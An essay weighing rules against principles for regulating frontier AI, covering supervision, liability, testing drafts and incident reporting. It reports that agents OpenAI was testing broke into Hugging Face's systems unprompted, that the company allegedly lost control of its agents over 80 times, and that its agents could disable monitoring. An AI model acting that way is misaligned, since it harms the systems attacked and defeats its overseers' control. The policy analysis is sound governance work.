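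Putting the burden of proof on developers could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely if no study can settle whether it is safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by allowing a release to a few customers first, or with closer monitoring. But developers seem unlikely to accept the burden voluntarily. Anthropic once promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of any model able to do a junior researcher's work. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument", and only at a higher level of capability.

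The assumption that developers can cope with uncertainty is true of the largest ones in that they can afford it. Schuett and colleagues point out that there are only a handful of them, with millions of customers. But a rich company may respond to a vague duty by spending on records instead of safety, as in the model of the firm facing a £20 million penalty. A company's size therefore doesn't determine whether its response to uncertainty will protect the public.

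### The case for early bright lines

A government could instead set limits now, before anyone fully understands the hazards. Schuett and colleagues mention rules on which training methods are allowed, which capabilities a model may have, and how much computing power a developer may use.

The best argument for such limits is that some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a limit delays a model at a cost of $2 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any prohibition that someone believes has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can measure such chances for frontier AI. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to have some limits, but legislators can't use it to decide where to put them.

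Anthropic's old promise tied a pause to what a model could do, which the company found it often couldn't determine. A limit on something people can count, such as computing power or days of outside testing, avoids that problem but is a cruder guide to danger. Bright-line rules probably work best for steps that are easy to identify and impossible to reverse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it, is one such step, because the developer can't recall the copies. A rule could forbid publication until a regulator has reviewed the model.

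### Management duties and standing supervision

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think fixed limits are generally the wrong model for AI. They prefer management-based regulation, under which a company would keep testing and revising its own plan for preventing failures. They argue that AI systems are too varied for any regulator to write rules that suit them all. For example, a ban on using race as a variable wouldn't stop a system from discriminating by postcode.

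They cite evidence that this approach has worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after juice producers had to plan for their hazards. These results are encouraging, but pollution and food poisoning are common enough for a company to see whether its plan is working. An AI developer trying to prevent a rare catastrophe could go years without finding out that its plan is poor.

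The argument from variety is also weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum's argument covers self-driving cars, film recommendations and cancer screening, whereas a frontier AI regulator would oversee a few companies building broadly similar models. Their approach allows targeted rules, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm. They also warn that without audits, companies may "go through the motions".

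*Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes almost all Western regulation of AI so far as management-based, so it mainly lacks someone to check developers' plans. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes supervisors like those who oversee banks. They could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings, and could delay a release or require changes to a model. Developers would have to accept this supervision to train a model above some computing threshold. The scheme would therefore use a fixed rule to decide who is covered and leave most other decisions to judgement.

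Supervisors could also see what companies do with unreleased models. This matters because a company may use its most advanced model to help build the next one long before the public hears of it. Wills proposes that supervisors start by spreading good practice between developers and use their stronger powers if they find serious risks.

The number of supervisors needed looks manageable. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups, and counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. Staffing those companies at the same level would take 45 to 120 people. Recruiting them would be hard, because AI companies can pay far more than governments. Low pay would also tempt supervisors to go easy on companies they might later work for.

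Wills recognises this danger, and warns that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily. The article on which his essay is based, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation would work. Banking gives another reason for caution, because American supervisors were permanently inside the largest banks before 2008 and still missed the crisis. (Wills published his essay through the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett also works, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.)

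### Liability and the limits of the cost argument

Another option is to let courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. No official would need to know in advance which safeguards are best, because each developer would have a financial reason to find out. This could work well for harms that are fairly common, have identifiable victims and cost less than the company is worth. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets and money wouldn't reverse the harm. Wills adds that ordinary liability may be poorly suited to risks to society as a whole, such as someone using a model to develop a weapon.

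Kaplow's argument that principles suit rare or varied cases seems to favour them for frontier AI, but even with few developers, the cheaper form depends on how quickly a requirement goes out of date. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, and use the invented costs from earlier: a rule costs £10 million to write and £10,000 per case, while a principle costs £1 million and £200,000 per case. If the regulator has to rewrite a testing rule every year, each version covers only 15 models and costs £10.15 million. A principle would cost £4 million in the first year and £3 million in each later year. But a rule on how to report accidents might last five years and cover 75 models, costing £10.75 million compared with £16 million for a principle.

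These sums leave out harm, and a court's ruling after a catastrophe would come too late. For severe hazards, somebody therefore has to review the developer's interpretation of the principle in advance. If reviewing each model cost an extra £2 million, fifteen reviews a year would cost £30 million. The principle would then no longer be cheaper than the rule, but that is a tiny sum compared with the harm a catastrophe could cause.

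### Did general duties reach the Hugging Face intrusion?

The laws written for frontier AI may not cover what happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person telling them to.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under much more general laws. Bonta argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, making it a "public nuisance" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes to its business and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. The lawsuit also relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

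One advantage of general duties is that Bonta could sue without waiting for a legislature to write a rule about escaping agents. The FSA used its principles against Citigroup in much the same way. But Bonta filed the lawsuit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, and a court still has to decide whether the general laws apply and what safeguards were necessary. This would have been far too late if the agents had caused a catastrophe.

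It is also doubtful that the conduct was unforeseen. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Smalley, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of these incidents happened before July, the intrusion was much less of a surprise to OpenAI than to legislators. In that case, a simple rule requiring companies to report every loss of control might have helped more than a broad duty, because the state would have known about the problem earlier.

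An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Even if the first point is true, it may not be much of a defence, since RBS's poor checks on ABN AMRO were also normal for its industry.

### One testing requirement in three drafts

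Suppose a legislature wants developers to test their models before releasing them. It could write the requirement in any of these ways:

- **Fixed protocol:** Before release, run the listed tests in the listed way. Do not release a model that completes more than 20% of the dangerous tasks.
- **Open duty:** Before release, take adequate steps to find out whether the model could cause severe harm.
- **Open duty with minimum tests and review:** Take adequate steps, including at least the listed tests, and submit the results and a safety case to the regulator. Do not release the model until the regulator has accepted the case.

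The table predicts how a careful, a defensive and an evasive developer would respond.

| Developer | Fixed protocol | Open duty | Open duty with minimum tests and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Runs the listed tests, then pays for others that earn it no legal credit | Tests whatever worries its researchers, but can't be sure this is enough | Runs the minimum, investigates new hazards, and learns before release whether the regulator agrees |
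| Defensive | Runs exactly the listed tests and files the results | Copies competitors, buys outside opinions and avoids tests that might produce embarrassing evidence | Finds out what the regulator accepted last time and submits something similar |
| Evasive | Trains the model to do well on the tests, or makes little effort to bring out its abilities | Does very little and calls it adequate | Does the minimum and writes a persuasive case, but may face a regulator who repeats the tests |

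The fixed protocol is especially easy to evade because test results depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out what a model can do. A model might complete 8% of the dangerous tasks with basic instructions but 35% with good tools and some practice. (These figures are also invented.) A developer that reports 8% passes, and may have followed every listed step. The regulator could specify the tools as well, but they would soon be out of date. If the regulator can repeat a sample of the tests with its own tools, the developer has much less to gain from weak elicitation.

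Under the open duty, a defensive developer may prefer to know less about its models' risks. Boone reports that Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own disclosures that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are relevant evidence, but lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to investigate or publish less. Compulsory minimum tests make it harder for developers to avoid learning about risks. The law could also say that a company can't be penalised merely for finding and promptly reporting a problem.

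The third draft seems best for a hazard that is changing quickly, but it has weaknesses. Developers may treat the minimum tests as all that the law requires, so the law should state that passing them doesn't prove compliance. Defensive developers will copy any safety case the regulator has accepted, which could turn one company's reasoning into an unwritten rule for the others. The regulator also needs a deadline for responding. An overworked regulator will let dangerous models through if its silence counts as acceptance, and will hold back harmless ones if its silence counts as refusal.

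All three drafts apply only "before release", so none would have covered the July intrusion, which happened during testing. A duty that covered such cases would have to begin earlier, for example before a developer lets a new model act on its own with access to computers outside the test.

### Which requirements should be rules?

The requirements that a frontier AI law might contain differ in how much anyone needs to understand the hazard before writing them.

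| Requirement | Suitable form now | What to leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Rule with a bright-line deadline | How serious an unusual incident is |
| Inspector access | Rule | What the inspectors choose to examine |
| Security | Minimum rules beneath a principle | Defences against new kinds of attack |
| Risk assessment | Management-based duty, with rules on timing and subjects | The methods and conclusions |
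| Adequacy of safeguards | Principle applied through a safety case, with bright lines for irreversible steps | Most of the decision |

Incident reporting is the easiest requirement to write as a rule. The definition of an incident should be broad and factual, so that a company must report any loss of control over a model, including during testing, even if no one was hurt. The company could send a short notice within a few days and explain the cause later. A broad definition would produce some trivial reports, but a regulator should be able to read 80 short notices.

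The case for a rule on inspector access is nearly as strong. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. Whether or not that is fair, there would be less to argue about if a rule listed which records, staff and models inspectors can have access to, and how quickly. The list should include unreleased models. Wills warns that hackers might target supervisors to get company secrets, so inspectors may have to examine the most sensitive material at the developer's offices.

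Security needs both rules and principles. Regulators can already write rules requiring well-tested precautions, such as limits on which employees can copy a model's weights. But RAND considers protection against the most capable state attackers impossible at present, so developers would have to stop work or ignore a rule that required it. A principle that requires protection to match the likely attackers can become more demanding as defences improve, especially if national security agencies help the regulator interpret it.

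The law could require a risk assessment before training, before internal use and before release, each covering theft, misuse and loss of control, and let the developer choose the methods. Someone outside the company should then repeat part of the work, because a regulator can't easily tell from the final document alone whether a well-written assessment was also thorough.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate takes the most judgement, and a wrong decision there could do the most harm. The developer should therefore have to persuade the regulator that its safeguards are adequate before it uses or releases the model. Regulators can turn parts of this duty into rules as they learn more, perhaps starting by requiring the filters for biological and chemical weapons that some developers already use. They should still be able to demand more from a developer that has installed the filters, because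 a model may be dangerous in ways the filters don't cover.
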